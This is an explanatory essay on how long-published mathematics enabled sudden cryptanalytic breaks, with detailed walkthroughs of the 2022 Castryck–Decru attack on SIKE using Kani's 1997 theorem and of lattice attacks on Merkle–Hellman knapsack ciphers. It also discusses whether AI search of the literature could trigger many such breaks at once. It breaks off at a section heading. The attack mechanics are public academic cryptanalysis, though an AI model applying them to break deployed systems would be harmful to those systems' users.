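# Old mathematics behind sudden cryptanalytic breaks, and whether AI will find more of it

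## What a break is, and how to time an unused result

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat ciphers and other cryptographic schemes without the secret key. Much of it is slow work that makes known attacks slightly more efficient. Occasionally, though, a scheme collapses within days because someone applies mathematics published years earlier. This happened in 2022 to SIKE, a candidate for a new encryption standard, through a 1997 theorem. Such cases raise the question of how many other published results would break a cipher or settle an open problem if someone made the connection. The question has become practical because AI systems can search far more of the mathematical literature than any mathematician could read.

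### Public keys and hard problems

Older ciphers use one secret key to both encrypt and decrypt, so the two parties have to share it before they can exchange messages. Public-key encryption removes that requirement by having the recipient generate a linked pair of keys, publish one and keep the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from the message and the private key, and anyone can check it against the message and the public key. Phones check a signature before they install an update, so anyone who could produce valid signatures without the private key could pass off malicious software as the manufacturer's own.

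A related tool, key exchange, lets two strangers create a shared secret over an open line. Alice and Bob agree in public on the prime 101 and the number 2. Alice picks the secret exponent 10 and sends Bob the remainder of 2^10 on division by 101, which is 14. Bob picks 7 and sends her 27. Alice raises 27 to the tenth power, Bob raises 14 to the seventh, and both get the remainder 6, their shared secret. An eavesdropper has seen 101, 2, 14 and 27, and the obvious way for her to get 6 is to find the exponent that turns 2 into 14. Mathematicians call this the discrete logarithm problem. With a prime as small as 101, she can solve it by hand in a few minutes.

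In all these schemes, anyone could in principle work out the secret from the public information. Only the amount of computation required protects it. *Breaking post-quantum cryptography with arithmetic geometry* (Sutherland, 2023) traced most of the public-key systems then in use to two problems, the discrete logarithm and factoring the product of two large primes, which RSA relies on. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. People believe they are hard because many capable mathematicians have tried to solve them quickly and failed.

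Even a proof that a problem is hard might not settle much, since it would have to apply to the cases a cipher generates. Peikert and Crockett (2013), in *Cryptanalysis of Knapsack Cryptography*, point out that a problem can be "NP-complete", which means that in the worst case it is among the hardest in a very large class, and still be easy in most of those cases. A cipher also needs a trapdoor, private information that makes the hard problem easy for the key's owner, and the structure that hides the trapdoor may help an attacker.

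Designers set key lengths by the speed of the best known algorithm, which is usually faster than trying every possibility. The number field sieve factors numbers and finds ordinary discrete logarithms much faster than that, but still too slowly to threaten 3,072-bit keys. Many systems use a version of the discrete logarithm on elliptic curves, whose points can be added together like numbers. The fastest algorithms for this version that Sutherland could cite in 2023 take about as many steps as the square root of the number of points, so 256-bit keys give about the same protection as 3,072-bit keys do against the sieve. The twelvefold difference in length reflects only which algorithms people have found. If someone published a method as good as the sieve for elliptic curves, 256-bit keys would immediately be too short, even though no device's code had changed. Anyone who had stored encrypted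 traffic from earlier years could start reading that too.

Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits, where n bits means the best known attack needs about 2^n operations. A computer that performs a billion operations a second would need about 585 years to perform 2^64 operations and less than five minutes to perform 2^38.

A break is an attack that recovers keys or forges signatures with far less computation than the designers claimed it would take. Some schemes can be repaired after a break. The AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a faster attack on HAWK, a signature scheme, and that HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its former strength. Longer keys help in that case because the attack is still exponential, meaning that the computation it needs multiplies with each fixed addition to the key length. If the computation grows only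 as a modest power of the key length, longer keys slow honest users about as much as the attacker.

### Lattices and short vectors

Several of the historical breaks use a geometric tool called lattice reduction. A lattice is the regular grid of points formed by all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. In two dimensions, a basis is a pair of arrows from a common origin, and the lattice is every point you can reach by taking a whole number of steps along each arrow, forwards or backwards. These points form a slanted grid.

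The arrows (3, 1) and (−1, 2) are short and nearly at right angles, so the grid they generate is easy to picture. The arrows (13, 9) and (18, 13) generate the same points, but they are five to ten times as long and their directions differ by only about one degree. Someone who had only the long pair would find it hard to tell which point is nearest the origin.

Lattice reduction turns the long, nearly parallel pair into the short, nearly perpendicular one. In two dimensions, it repeatedly subtracts a whole multiple of the shorter arrow from the longer one, choosing the multiple that leaves the shortest arrow. Here the steps are (18, 13) − (13, 9) = (5, 4), then (13, 9) − 2(5, 4) = (3, 1), then (5, 4) − 2(3, 1) = (−1, 2). The process stops at (3, 1) and (−1, 2) because no further subtraction makes either arrow shorter. Lagrange studied reduction of this kind in 1773, and Gauss in 1801.

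Nobody knows a fast way to find the shortest vector in a lattice with hundreds of dimensions. The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, quickly finds a fairly short one. In n dimensions, as Peikert and Crockett use it, the vector it returns is at most 2^(n/2) times as long as the shortest. This is enough when every unrelated vector is longer than the one an attacker wants by more than that factor. The attacker builds a lattice in which the secret, written as a string of zeros and ones, is that short vector, and LLL then finds it. Attacks built on LLL broke the knapsack ciphers of the late 1970s. Later designers built schemes whose security depends on the difficulty of finding short vectors in lattices without such a margin.

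### Latent results and waiting times

A latent result is a published result that would help solve a known problem but that nobody has yet applied to it. Its target is the cipher it would help break or the open problem it would help solve. A field's insight overhang is its stock of latent results at a given time.

The waiting time of a latent result is the number of years from when both the result and its target were public to when someone connected them. Earlier years don't count because there was nothing yet to connect, so they are not evidence of how well people search the literature.

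In an invented example, a geometer publishes a theorem on tilings in 1971. In 1994 a company publishes a signature scheme whose private keys are hidden tilings, and in 2009 a student who has read both forges a signature. The theorem was 38 years old by then, but the waiting time is 15 years, counted from the scheme's publication. If the theorem had appeared in 2003, after the scheme, the waiting time would have been six years. If the attack exploits a feature that the company added in a 2001 revision, the target's publication date is 2001, because the theorem could not be used against the earlier version. If an attack needs two old theorems, the waiting time starts when the last of the required pieces was published.

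A result has a waiting time only once someone has connected it to a break, so any list of waiting times leaves out the latent results that are still unused, including those that have gone unused the longest. Averages taken from famous breaks are therefore probably too short. The overhang itself can't be counted, because in 2000, for example, nobody could have listed the tiling theorem as a latent result without, in effect, discovering the attack.

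It also matters how much the student had to add to the theorem, which we can call the missing step. At one extreme, the theorem might give an explicit procedure for recovering a tiling from exactly the data that the company publishes as its public key, so the student only had to notice the connection. In between, the theorem might prove a hidden tiling to be unique but give no way to compute it, or cover infinite tilings when the scheme uses finite ones. The student then had to adapt the result, which might take an afternoon or two years. At the other extreme, the scheme might have had no visible relation to tilings, and the student invented a way to translate forgery into a question about tilings that could be settled with the old theorem. That attack needed a new idea or a new algorithm, with the theorem as one component.

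The boundaries are a matter of judgment, and they are harder to draw in hindsight because a good adaptation looks obvious once someone has written it down. A workable test is to imagine giving a competent specialist the old paper and a description of the target, and telling her that the paper is relevant to the target. If she could write out the attack without proving anything new, only the connection between the two was missing.

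This distinction determines what kind of searcher could use up an insight overhang. A system that read widely enough to compare every theorem with every open problem would need little else to find connections. Adaptations and new ideas also require mathematical work, which is often hard. A machine with a perfect memory of the literature but modest mathematical ability would therefore find a great deal if connections were usually all that was missing, but little if most of the old mathematics behind past breaks had needed a new idea before it was useful.

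### A stock that could empty quickly

If many latent results exist and AI systems can find them quickly, ciphers with nothing in common could be broken at around the same time, and long-open problems in unrelated branches of mathematics could be solved along with them, without anyone having a major new idea. Whether this happens depends on how many latent results there are, what share of them only need to be connected to a problem, and how quickly AI systems become able to make those connections.

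Gradual improvement can produce a sudden jump if it has to pass a threshold before it has any effect. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, measured jumps by how many years the previous trend would have taken to reach the same level, and found ten events across 37 technological trends that clearly exceeded 100 years. One was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set the record for crossing the Atlantic until they had the range to do it. An AI system could likewise get better at matching theorems to problems for a long time with few results, until its suggestions were right often enough for specialists to check them.

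The term "overhang" comes from writing about AI, where it first referred to hardware. By a standard definition, from AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), there is an overhang if enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) had explained why this might matter. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing insights, so whoever builds the first human-level system can immediately run many copies of it. The longer the insights take, the sharper the jump in capability. A similar argument applies to theorems, which keep accumulating while nobody can search them well.

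The term has since spread, and *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a post on a forum about AI risk, complains that researchers use it in several incompatible senses. Two of the extended senses come close to the idea of latent results. Eliezer Yudkowsky's early essay *Hard Takeoff* mentions a "still subtler kind of overhang" in humanity's failure to use its experimental data efficiently. It also argues that a thousand scientists who have between them read every paper in a field are no match for a single mind that has read them all and can relate their contents directly. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, says that a machine might improve very quickly by reading what human civilisation has already written, and a commenter calls this possibility a content overhang.

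In most of these scenarios, an insight is the trigger. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) describes a scenario in which hardware and engineering accumulate until one theoretical discovery, perhaps from another discipline, suddenly makes them sufficient for human-level AI. In an insight overhang, the discoveries themselves have accumulated, but nobody has yet connected them. Discoveries are also far less interchangeable than hardware. A company can move ten thousand processors to another job in an afternoon, but a theorem about tilings helps only with problems that involve tilings. The release of an insight overhang would therefore look like many separate advances of very unequal importance. It would never quite end, because people would keep producing new ciphers that old theorems might break, as well as new theorems that might apply to old problems.

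Readers of the Bostrom summary objected to the idea of content overhangs, and their objection also applies to latent results. One asked why a human-level system that reads very fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching that level. Language models have trained on a large part of the scientific literature for years, so on this view whatever reading alone could yield should have emerged gradually. Another commenter replied that the ability to use the material might arrive in a single step, but conceded that the step would need explaining. For latent results, one possible explanation is that a model can have both the theorem and the cipher in its training data for several years before it is good enough at mathematics to adapt the theorem to the cipher.

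## How a 1997 theorem on abelian surfaces broke SIKE in 2022

In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was choosing encryption schemes that could withstand a quantum computer, because a large enough one would solve both factoring and discrete logarithms quickly. On 5 July it advanced SIKE (Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation) to another round of review. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, posted an attack that recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on a single processor core. Its main ingredient was a theorem that the number theorist Ernst Kani had published in 1997 for reasons unrelated to cryptography.

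### Elliptic curves and isogenies

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions (x, y) of an equation such as y² = x³ + x, plus one extra point that acts as zero. Cryptographers take x and y from a finite number system that depends on a large prime p, so each curve has finitely many points. Points are added so that any three on a straight line sum to zero. A point is an N-torsion point if N copies of it add up to zero. A curve has N² of these when p does not divide N, and every other one can be written as uP + vQ using two well-chosen ones, P and Q.

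An isogeny is a map from one elliptic curve to another that sends the sum of two points to the sum of their images. The images of P and Q therefore determine the image of every N-torsion point. The kernel of an isogeny is the set of points it sends to zero, and for all the isogenies here, the degree is the number of points in the kernel. Multiplying every point by 3, for example, is an isogeny of degree 9 from a curve to itself, because the curve has nine 3-torsion points. Each finite subgroup of a curve is the kernel of some isogeny and determines which curve the isogeny leads to, so choosing an isogeny amounts to choosing a subgroup.

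Every isogeny φ of degree d from a curve E to a curve E′ has a dual, φ̂, from E′ to E. Applying φ and then φ̂ multiplies every point by d. The attack uses this identity at every stage.

An isogeny of degree 3^137 has far too many kernel points to handle one by one, but it splits into a chain of 137 isogenies of degree 3, each easy to compute. Four isogenies of degree 3 lead out of any curve, so the chain resembles a walk through an enormous network of curves. Someone who knows which isogeny was taken at each step can retrace the walk quickly, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it from the first and last curves alone.

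### SIDH and the points it has to publish

David Jao and Luca De Feo turned such walks into a key exchange in 2011. They called it Supersingular Isogeny Diffie–Hellman, or SIDH, because it uses supersingular curves, on which a fairly short random walk can end almost anywhere. SIKE is SIDH with a safeguard that lets people reuse their keys.

A toy version can use the prime 863, which is 32 × 27 − 1, and the starting curve y² = x³ + x. The public points P and Q generate the 32-torsion, which Alice uses, and the public points R and S generate the 27-torsion, which Bob uses. Bob picks a secret number t from 0 to 26 and computes the isogeny φ whose kernel is the subgroup generated by R + tS. He does this in three steps of degree 3 and publishes the curve E′ that he reaches. Alice picks a secret number s from 0 to 31 and uses the subgroup generated by P + sQ as her kernel, reaching her own curve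 in five steps of degree 2.

Each now has to repeat their own walk from the other's curve. To do that, Alice needs the image of her subgroup on Bob's curve, which is the subgroup that φ(P + sQ) generates. She doesn't know φ, and Bob doesn't know s. Jao and De Feo had Bob publish φ(P) and φ(Q) along with his curve. Alice then computes φ(P) + sφ(Q), and Bob does the corresponding thing with two points from Alice. They arrive at the same curve, and a number that identifies it is their shared secret.

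An eavesdropper therefore learns both where Bob's walk ended and how his secret isogeny φ maps all 1,024 points of the 32-torsion. Finding an isogeny between two given curves is still hard, but recovering φ from this additional information is a different problem.

The smallest version of SIKE replaces 32 and 27 with 2^216 and 3^137, giving a 434-bit prime p. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) reports that before July 2022, the best generic attack took a number of steps proportional to the fourth root of p, or to its sixth root on a quantum computer. For a 434-bit prime, the fourth root is about 2^108, which is far too many steps to carry out. That attack did not use the extra points.

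### What Kani proved

Kani's theorem concerns pairs of elliptic curves. The product E × E′ consists of all pairs (X, Y) with X on E and Y on E′, and pairs add coordinate by coordinate. This product is an abelian surface, a two-dimensional counterpart of an elliptic curve. Most abelian surfaces are instead Jacobians, which mathematicians construct from curves of genus 2. Chagas (2022), in *Mathematical theorem used to crack US government encryption algorithm*, compares an elliptic curve to a doughnut and a genus-2 curve to two doughnuts stuck solidly together.

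From the 1980s, Kani and Gerhard Frey studied elliptic curves by gluing them in pairs. To glue E to E′, they matched each N-torsion point of E with one of E′ and took the quotient of E × E′ by the subgroup of matched pairs, which treats two points as the same if their difference lies in that subgroup. For a suitable matching, the quotient is usually the Jacobian of a genus-2 curve that has a map of degree N onto each of E and E′. Sometimes the gluing fails, and the quotient is a product of two elliptic curves instead.

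Kani was interested in the failures in *The Number of Curves of Genus Two with Elliptic Differentials* because he wanted to count the genus-2 curves that arise from a given pair of elliptic curves. Writing the genus-2 curves down explicitly seemed extremely difficult, but he could count the matchings and subtract those that fail. When N is a prime other than p, there are N³ − N suitable matchings, which is 120 for N = 5. Kani's formula then subtracts one for every isogeny of degree 4 or 6 between the two elliptic curves, because 4 = 1 × 4 and 6 = 2 × 3 are the products of two positive whole numbers that add up to 5.

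The general theorem describes the failures using a square of isogenies. Start with two isogenies of coprime degree, one from a curve E₀ to E₁ and the other from E₀ to E₂. Pushing each isogeny forward along the other gives two more isogenies, which complete the square at a fourth curve, E₃. Kani called this an isogeny diamond. If the two degrees add up to N, the images of the N-torsion of E₀ on E₁ and E₂ give a matching of those two curves. This matching fails because the quotient of E₁ × E₂ is the product E₀ × E₃. Every matching that fails comes from a diamond of this kind.

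*Kani for Beginners*, Galbraith's two-page translation of the theorem for cryptographers, points out that Alice's and Bob's walks in SIDH form the same square. But their degrees don't have the right sum. In the toy example they add up to 32 + 27 = 59, and Bob has published the images of the 32-torsion, not the 59-torsion. The attacker therefore has to replace Alice's side of the square with a different isogeny, of degree 32 − 27 = 5. The degrees then add up to 5 + 27 = 32, and the theorem applies to the points Bob published.

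### Recovering the secret isogeny

The attack is easiest to follow in a later form due to Damien Robert, which Castryck presented in *Breaking SIKE* (2023). Suppose an attacker knows E, E′, the degree d of the secret isogeny φ, and the images φ(P) and φ(Q) of two points that generate the N-torsion. Suppose also that N and d have no common factor and that N − d is a perfect square, a². For example, N = 81 and d = 32 give a = 7.

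Consider the map Φ from E × E′ to itself with the matrix (a, φ̂; −φ, a). Written out, it sends a pair (X, Y) to

(aX + φ̂(Y), aY − φ(X)).

The dual of Φ has the matrix (a, −φ̂; φ, a). If you apply Φ and then its dual, the first coordinate becomes a²X + aφ̂(Y) − aφ̂(Y) + φ̂(φ(X)). The middle terms cancel and the last term is dX, so the sum is (a² + d)X, or NX. The second coordinate becomes NY in the same way. The composition therefore multiplies every point by N, so Φ is the two-dimensional counterpart of an isogeny of degree N, and its kernel has N² points.

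The attacker can't evaluate Φ from this formula because it contains the unknown φ, but she can write down its kernel. For any N-torsion point T, the map sends the pair (aT, φ(T)) to a²T + dT = NT = 0 in the first coordinate and to aφ(T) − φ(aT) = 0 in the second. There are N² such pairs, so they make up the whole kernel. The pairs (aP, φ(P)) and (aQ, φ(Q)) generate it, and she can compute both from public information.

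A kernel determines an isogeny in two dimensions as it does in one, so the attacker can compute Φ from its kernel as a chain of small steps and apply it to any pair (X, 0). The result is (aX, −φ(X)), so she learns where the secret isogeny φ sends X. She then tests points of order d to find the ones that φ sends to zero, which are the secret key. This works only because the quotient of E × E′ is again a product of elliptic curves. For almost every other subgroup of this type, the quotient is a Jacobian, and there would be no second coordinate to read.

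### When the difference is not a square

For SIKE's powers of 2 and 3, N − d is almost never a square. In the toy example it is 5, which is 1² + 2², and the attacker can use the starting curve, y² = x³ + x, to build an isogeny of that degree. The number system that SIDH uses contains a square root of −1, so if (x, y) lies on this curve, so does (−x, √−1·y). The map i from the first point to the second behaves like the imaginary unit, because applying it twice gives (x, −y), the negative of the original point. The map α = 1 + 2i, which sends X to X + 2i(X), is then an isogeny from the curve to itself of degree 1² + 2² = 5. SIKE starts from a neighbouring curve, y² = x³ + 6x² + x, which has a map that behaves like 2i, so 1 + 2i can be built there too.

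Replacing a with α takes some care, because i is a map on E and Bob's curve E′ need not have one like it. The attacker therefore needs the full diamond. Bob's φ, of degree 27, leads from E to E′. Her own α, of degree 5, leads from E back to E. A fourth curve C completes the square, with an isogeny φ′ from E to C and an isogeny α′ from E′ to C. The new map sends (X, Y) to

(α̂(X) + φ̂(Y), α′(Y) − φ′(X)),

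where α̂ = 1 − 2i is the dual of α. The degrees add up to 5 + 27 = 32. The kernel consists of the pairs (T + 2i(T), φ(T)) for all 32-torsion points T, which the attacker again knows, although she has never seen C, φ′ or α′.

Since 32 = 2^5, five small steps take her from E × E′ to E × C. She then applies the combined map to pairs (0, Y), where Y is a 27-torsion point on Bob's curve, and reads φ̂(Y) from the first coordinate. Applying φ to φ̂(Y) gives 27Y, which is zero, so φ̂(Y) lies in Bob's secret subgroup. If φ̂(Y) has order 27, it generates the subgroup, which determines Bob's number t.

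The attack needs some adjustment for SIKE's real parameters. In the smallest version, 3^137 is slightly more than twice 2^216, so the difference 2^216 − 3^137 is negative. Guessing one of Bob's steps reduces the unknown part to 3^136, which makes the difference positive. If the new difference is not a sum of two squares of the right form, the attacker can guess another step or use slightly less torsion. She has to factor each difference to test it, but the suitable choices depend only on SIKE's published parameters, so she needs to find them only once.

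In *Breaking SIDH in Polynomial Time*, Robert extended the attack to starting curves without a known map like i. He used Lagrange's theorem that every positive whole number is a sum of four squares. With N = 16 and d = 9, for example, N − d is 7, which is not a sum of two or three squares but equals 2² + 1² + 1² + 1². Robert took four copies of each curve and put these four numbers, with suitable signs, into a 4 × 4 matrix whose composition with its dual is multiplication by 7. The matrix takes the place of a. Its entries are integers, and multiplication by an integer works on every elliptic curve and commutes with φ.

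Working in eight dimensions makes the computation harder, but it let Robert prove that the attack runs in polynomial time for every version of SIDH, without the plausible but unproven assumptions that the first attack needed. For parameters like SIKE's, the number of operations grows about as slowly as in the key exchange itself, though with a larger constant. The order N of the published torsion doesn't have to exceed the degree d of the secret isogeny, since the attack still works if N² is larger than d.

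### The first version was a yes/no test

Castryck and Decru at first used Kani's theorem to check guesses rather than to read φ out of the matrix, as Castryck explained in a talk at the VaNTAGe seminar, *An efficient key recovery attack on Supersingular Isogeny Diffie-Hellman* (2022). Bob's walk begins with one of three possible steps. If an attacker guesses the right one, the rest of his walk is an isogeny of degree 3^136 that takes known points to known points. She then constructs the other side of the diamond and walks through the quotients one small step at a time. If her guess was right, the last step must land on a product of two elliptic curves. If it was wrong, the points don't fit together and her walk ends at what looks like a random surface.

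The test works because products are rare. Sutherland estimates that the walk could reach roughly p³/2880 surfaces, of which about p²/288 are products. A random surface is therefore a product with probability about 10/p, which is negligible for a 434-bit prime. The formulas for each step divide by a number that is zero exactly when the next surface is a product, so the attacker can recognise a product by watching for a division by zero. Once she has confirmed one step of Bob's walk, she moves on to the next, so she needs only a few hundred tests instead of a search through 3^137 walks.

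Several people soon noticed that the isogeny in the test already contained the secret. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, by Maino, Martindale and colleagues, describes a version of the attack that, in favourable cases, computes a single two-dimensional isogeny and recovers the whole secret from one of its components.

On one core, the attack first took 62 minutes to break SIKE's lowest security level and 20 hours 37 minutes to break its highest. Doge Protocol (2022) quoted these timings from the paper on the day it appeared, in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, a thread on NIST's public mailing list. By October, Castryck's VaNTAGe slides listed about ten minutes for the lowest level and three hours for the highest with the original program, and 22 seconds for the lowest with a rewritten one. A year later, Castryck said that every level could be broken in seconds on a laptop.

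### Which pieces were old

Almost everything in the attack on SIKE predates SIDH. Kani's theorem was 25 years old. The small steps between Jacobians, called Richelot isogenies, use formulas from the nineteenth century. The first step, from a product to a Jacobian, uses different formulas that Everett Howe, Franck Leprévost and Bjorn Poonen published in 2000. Robert's general attack drew on even older mathematics but also needed a recent algorithm.

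| Ingredient | Date | What it does | Where it is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange's four-square theorem | 1770 | Writes N − d as a sum of four squares | General attack |
| Richelot isogenies | 19th century | Compute each step from one Jacobian to the next | Attack on SIKE |
| Zarhin's trick | 1974 | Turns four squares into a 4 × 4 matrix of the right degree | General attack |
| Kani's theorem | 1997 | Shows when the quotient is a product | Both |
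| Gluing formulas of Howe, Leprévost and Poonen | 2000 | Compute the first step, from a product to a Jacobian | Attack on SIKE |
| Algorithms of Lubicz and Robert | 2022 | Compute isogenies in higher dimensions | General attack |

### The years of near misses

Cryptographers had distrusted the extra points for years. In 2016 Steven Galbraith, Christophe Petit, Barak Shani and Yan Bo Ti showed that an attacker could send a victim slightly altered points, observe whether the key exchange succeeded, and work out a reused key bit by bit. SIKE's safeguard was meant to prevent this attack, but it offered no protection against someone who only eavesdropped.

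In 2017 Petit found a way to exploit the honest points, using an idea close to the one that later succeeded. As Robert explains it, the attacker combines the secret isogeny with maps she controls so that the total degree equals N. She can then find the kernel of the combination from the published points. Petit's combination was a map from a single elliptic curve to itself. He composed the secret isogeny, a known map and the dual of the secret isogeny, then added multiplication by an integer m. Because the composition includes both the secret isogeny and its dual, the total degree has the form d²e + m², where e is the degree of the known map. The published torsion therefore has to be larger than d², but in SIKE it is about the same size as d. The two-dimensional attack avoids this problem because its degree is a² + d.

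Others improved on Petit's attack while still working in one dimension. In 2021 de Quehen, Kutas and colleagues, in *Improved torsion-point attacks on SIDH variants*, broke a group version of SIDH for six or more participants. Its designers had estimated that Petit's original attack would threaten it only at 400 participants or more. The paper emphasised that the results revealed no weakness in SIKE, because the attacks would have needed a different balance between the two degrees, a different starting curve or a different prime. Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier presented *How to not break SIDH* at a 2019 conference on failed approaches.

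Meanwhile, other cryptographers had begun using abelian surfaces to build new cryptography. E. Victor Flynn and Yan Bo Ti proposed a genus-2 version of isogeny cryptography in 2019, and Castryck and Decru themselves published formulas for computing long chains of isogenies in higher dimensions. By 2022 they knew how to compute everything the attack would require.

Decru wasn't looking for an attack either. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop*, he had been trying to extend SIDH's method to improve another kind of cryptography. That failed, but it made him wonder whether the same approach could work against SIDH. He and Castryck, one of his former doctoral advisers, searched the literature and found Kani's paper. Castryck said the theorem was almost immediately applicable and the attack followed "in one or two days". On 22 July they claimed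 the $50,000 Microsoft had offered for breaking a reduced version of SIKE with a 217-bit prime, and eight days later they posted their paper.

On 8 August, Maino and Martindale (2022) published a second attack, which used the same theorem but needed no special knowledge of the starting curve. It was slower than polynomial time but still much faster than anything known before July. Maino and colleagues called the work "semi-independent" in a later joint paper. Maino had been an intern in Leuven, working with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project with similar underlying ideas. In a footnote to *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023), Castryck and Decru wrote that they had learned of the other pair's related ideas just before they posted their own. The two papers are better evidence that the idea was circulating in one research group than that several groups were about to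 find it.

SIKE's designers conceded at once. Fourteen minutes after Doge Protocol started the thread on NIST's mailing list, one of them, Jao, replied that the result was legitimate and very impressive. He mentioned a possible repair, which was to use a random starting curve about which nobody would know anything useful, but warned that further analysis might defeat it. Galbraith was more hopeful. He said in a 2022 podcast interview, Security Cryptography Whatever's *Hot Cryptanalytic Summer with Steven Galbraith*, that an attack on general starting curves would need new tricks. Robert's paper supplied them on 11 August, after the recording but in time for the show notes. On its *Post-Quantum Cryptography Team SIDH / SIKE* page, Microsoft now warns people not to use either scheme.

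The attack surprised Kani, who told Chagas that it was "quite ingenious". Cryptographers had been astonished that it got information about simple objects by moving to more complicated ones, which Jao had called unexpected. This surprised Kani less, and he pointed out that using genus-2 curves to learn about elliptic curves had been his and Frey's strategy from the start.

### How much was missing

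The theorem was public in 1997, and the gluing formulas, the last piece the attack on SIKE required, date from 2000. SIDH was public in 2011, so the waiting time until the 2022 attack was 11 years. The waiting time for Robert's general attack is less clear. It relied on an algorithm also from 2022, so the wait would be almost zero, unless an older and slower algorithm would have worked.

In some ways, little was missing except the connection between Kani's work and SIDH. Kani's diamond is the SIDH square, and his paper could be used without any new theorem. Galbraith told the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that the theorem had been "just sitting there" and that the rest was relatively straightforward once you saw the trick. A specialist given both papers and a hint that they were related would probably have recognised the square in an afternoon.

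Someone who knew Kani's theorem would still have had to adapt it to break SIKE, though the adaptation was short for people with the right training. The theorem gives the condition under which a quotient is a product, and Castryck and Decru had to turn this into a way of testing guesses about a secret walk. They also had to find an isogeny whose degree is the difference between a power of 2 and a power of 3, and nobody can choose that difference freely. Maino and Martindale reached the same difficulty using the theorem. Castryck and Decru overcame it for SIKE with the map i, which made their attack a total break rather than a serious weakening.

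"One or two days" probably understates the work involved, because Castryck and Decru already had experience with chains of isogenies between surfaces, and the attack developed from a construction Decru had thought of two years earlier. A cryptographer who had worked only with elliptic curves would first have had to learn a lot of geometry. Jonathan Katz, a cryptographer quoted in StatNano (2022), suspected that fewer than 50 people in the world understood both the mathematics and the cryptography.

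Even that knowledge was not enough. Kristin Lauter, who helped develop isogeny-based cryptography and had also worked on abelian surfaces, told Quanta Magazine that it was a "shame on me" that she hadn't thought of combining them. Galbraith had met Kani around the time the paper came out and may have heard him present the theorem. He had long expected someone to exploit the extra points, but he thought it would take a quantum computer. For at least the last six of the 11 years, capable people were examining the weakness that the theorem exposes, and some of them could have drawn on the relevant geometry.

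### What cryptographers built from the attack

Some researchers tried to save SIDH by disguising the extra points. In one proposal, M-SIDH, Bob multiplies both images by a secret number λ before he publishes them. An attacker can still compute λ² modulo N with a standard tool, the Weil pairing. If N is a large power of 2, λ² has only four square roots modulo N, and the attacker can try them all. Each additional odd prime factor doubles the number of roots, so the designers had to choose an N with many different prime factors. Even so, Castryck and Frederik Vercauteren later found a polynomial-time attack on some instances.

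The attack has been more useful as a tool. Before 2022, cryptographers usually specified an isogeny of very large degree as a chain of small ones, which works only if the degree is a product of small primes. Now they can give just the degree and the images of two suitable torsion points, because anyone can run the attack to compute the isogeny at any other point. Castryck lists several schemes that relied on this by October 2023, including the signature scheme SQISignHD and the encryption scheme FESTA. FESTA stands for "fast encryption from supersingular torsion attacks", and its users decrypt messages by running the attack themselves.

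Robert also took the method back to number theory, using higher-dimensional isogenies to count the points on an elliptic curve over a number system with p^n elements. For a fixed prime p, the running time grows only as about the square of n.

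## How lattice reduction broke the knapsack ciphers

Attackers broke the knapsack ciphers just as suddenly in 1982, using mathematics that looks much older than Kani's theorem. Nguyen and Stern (2001), in *The Two Faces of Lattices in Cryptology*, trace lattice reduction back through Minkowski and Hermite to Gauss and Lagrange. The theory was already old when Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published the first knapsack cipher in 1978. But the attackers also relied on algorithms from 1981 and 1982, and the attacks followed those very quickly, so this is not another case of a result that went unused for years.

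### A cipher made from sums

The subset-sum problem, or knapsack problem, is to find which numbers in a list of positive whole numbers add up to a given total. A list of n numbers has 2^n subsets. Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* describes a faster method than trying them all. It splits the list in half, then computes every possible sum from the first half and the total minus every possible sum from the second half. Sorting both sets of results makes it easy to find a value that appears in each, which gives the answer. This takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, and Odlyzko knew of nothing faster for the general problem.

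Some lists are easy, however. In 2, 3, 7, 14, 30, each number is greater than the sum of all the numbers before it. Cryptographers call such a list superincreasing. Suppose the total is 23. The 30 is too big. The sum must include 14, because 2, 3 and 7 add up to only 12. That leaves 9, so it must also include 7, and the remaining 2 is the first number on the list.

Merkle and Hellman disguised an easy list as a hard one. Suppose the receiver's secret list is 2, 3, 7, 14, 30. She chooses a modulus greater than the list's sum of 56, say 61, and a multiplier that shares no factor with the modulus, say 17. She multiplies each secret number by 17 and takes the remainder after dividing by 61, which gives 34, 51, 58, 55 and 22. These five numbers are her public key. With a real key she would also shuffle them.

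To send the message 10110, someone adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and transmits 34 + 58 + 55 = 147. The receiver undoes the multiplication by 17 using 18, because 17 × 18 = 306 is one more than a multiple of 61. She computes 147 × 18 = 2,646 and divides by 61, which leaves a remainder of 23. This turns each public number back into its secret one, so 23 is the sum of the secret numbers the sender selected. Since 23 = 14 + 7 + 2, the message is 10110. An eavesdropper has only 147 and the public list, which is not superincreasing.

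A realistic key had about 100 numbers, with secret values from about 2^100 to 2^200. The smallest secret value couldn't be too small, because if it were 1, for example, the multiplier would appear in the public key. Encryption needed only additions, and decryption needed a single modular multiplication. Odlyzko estimates that the cipher could run more than 100 times faster than RSA with a 500-bit modulus.

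Merkle offered $100 to anyone who could break the Merkle–Hellman cipher. *On the Security of the Merkle-Hellman Cryptographic Scheme* (Shamir and Zippel, 1978) broke a simplified version, but the full version seemed to resist the attack. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, also gave an argument in the cipher's favour. His paper *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks* showed that, under certain assumptions, finding the hidden structure in a Merkle–Hellman key is as hard as solving the general knapsack problem.

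### The ratio that the public key gives away

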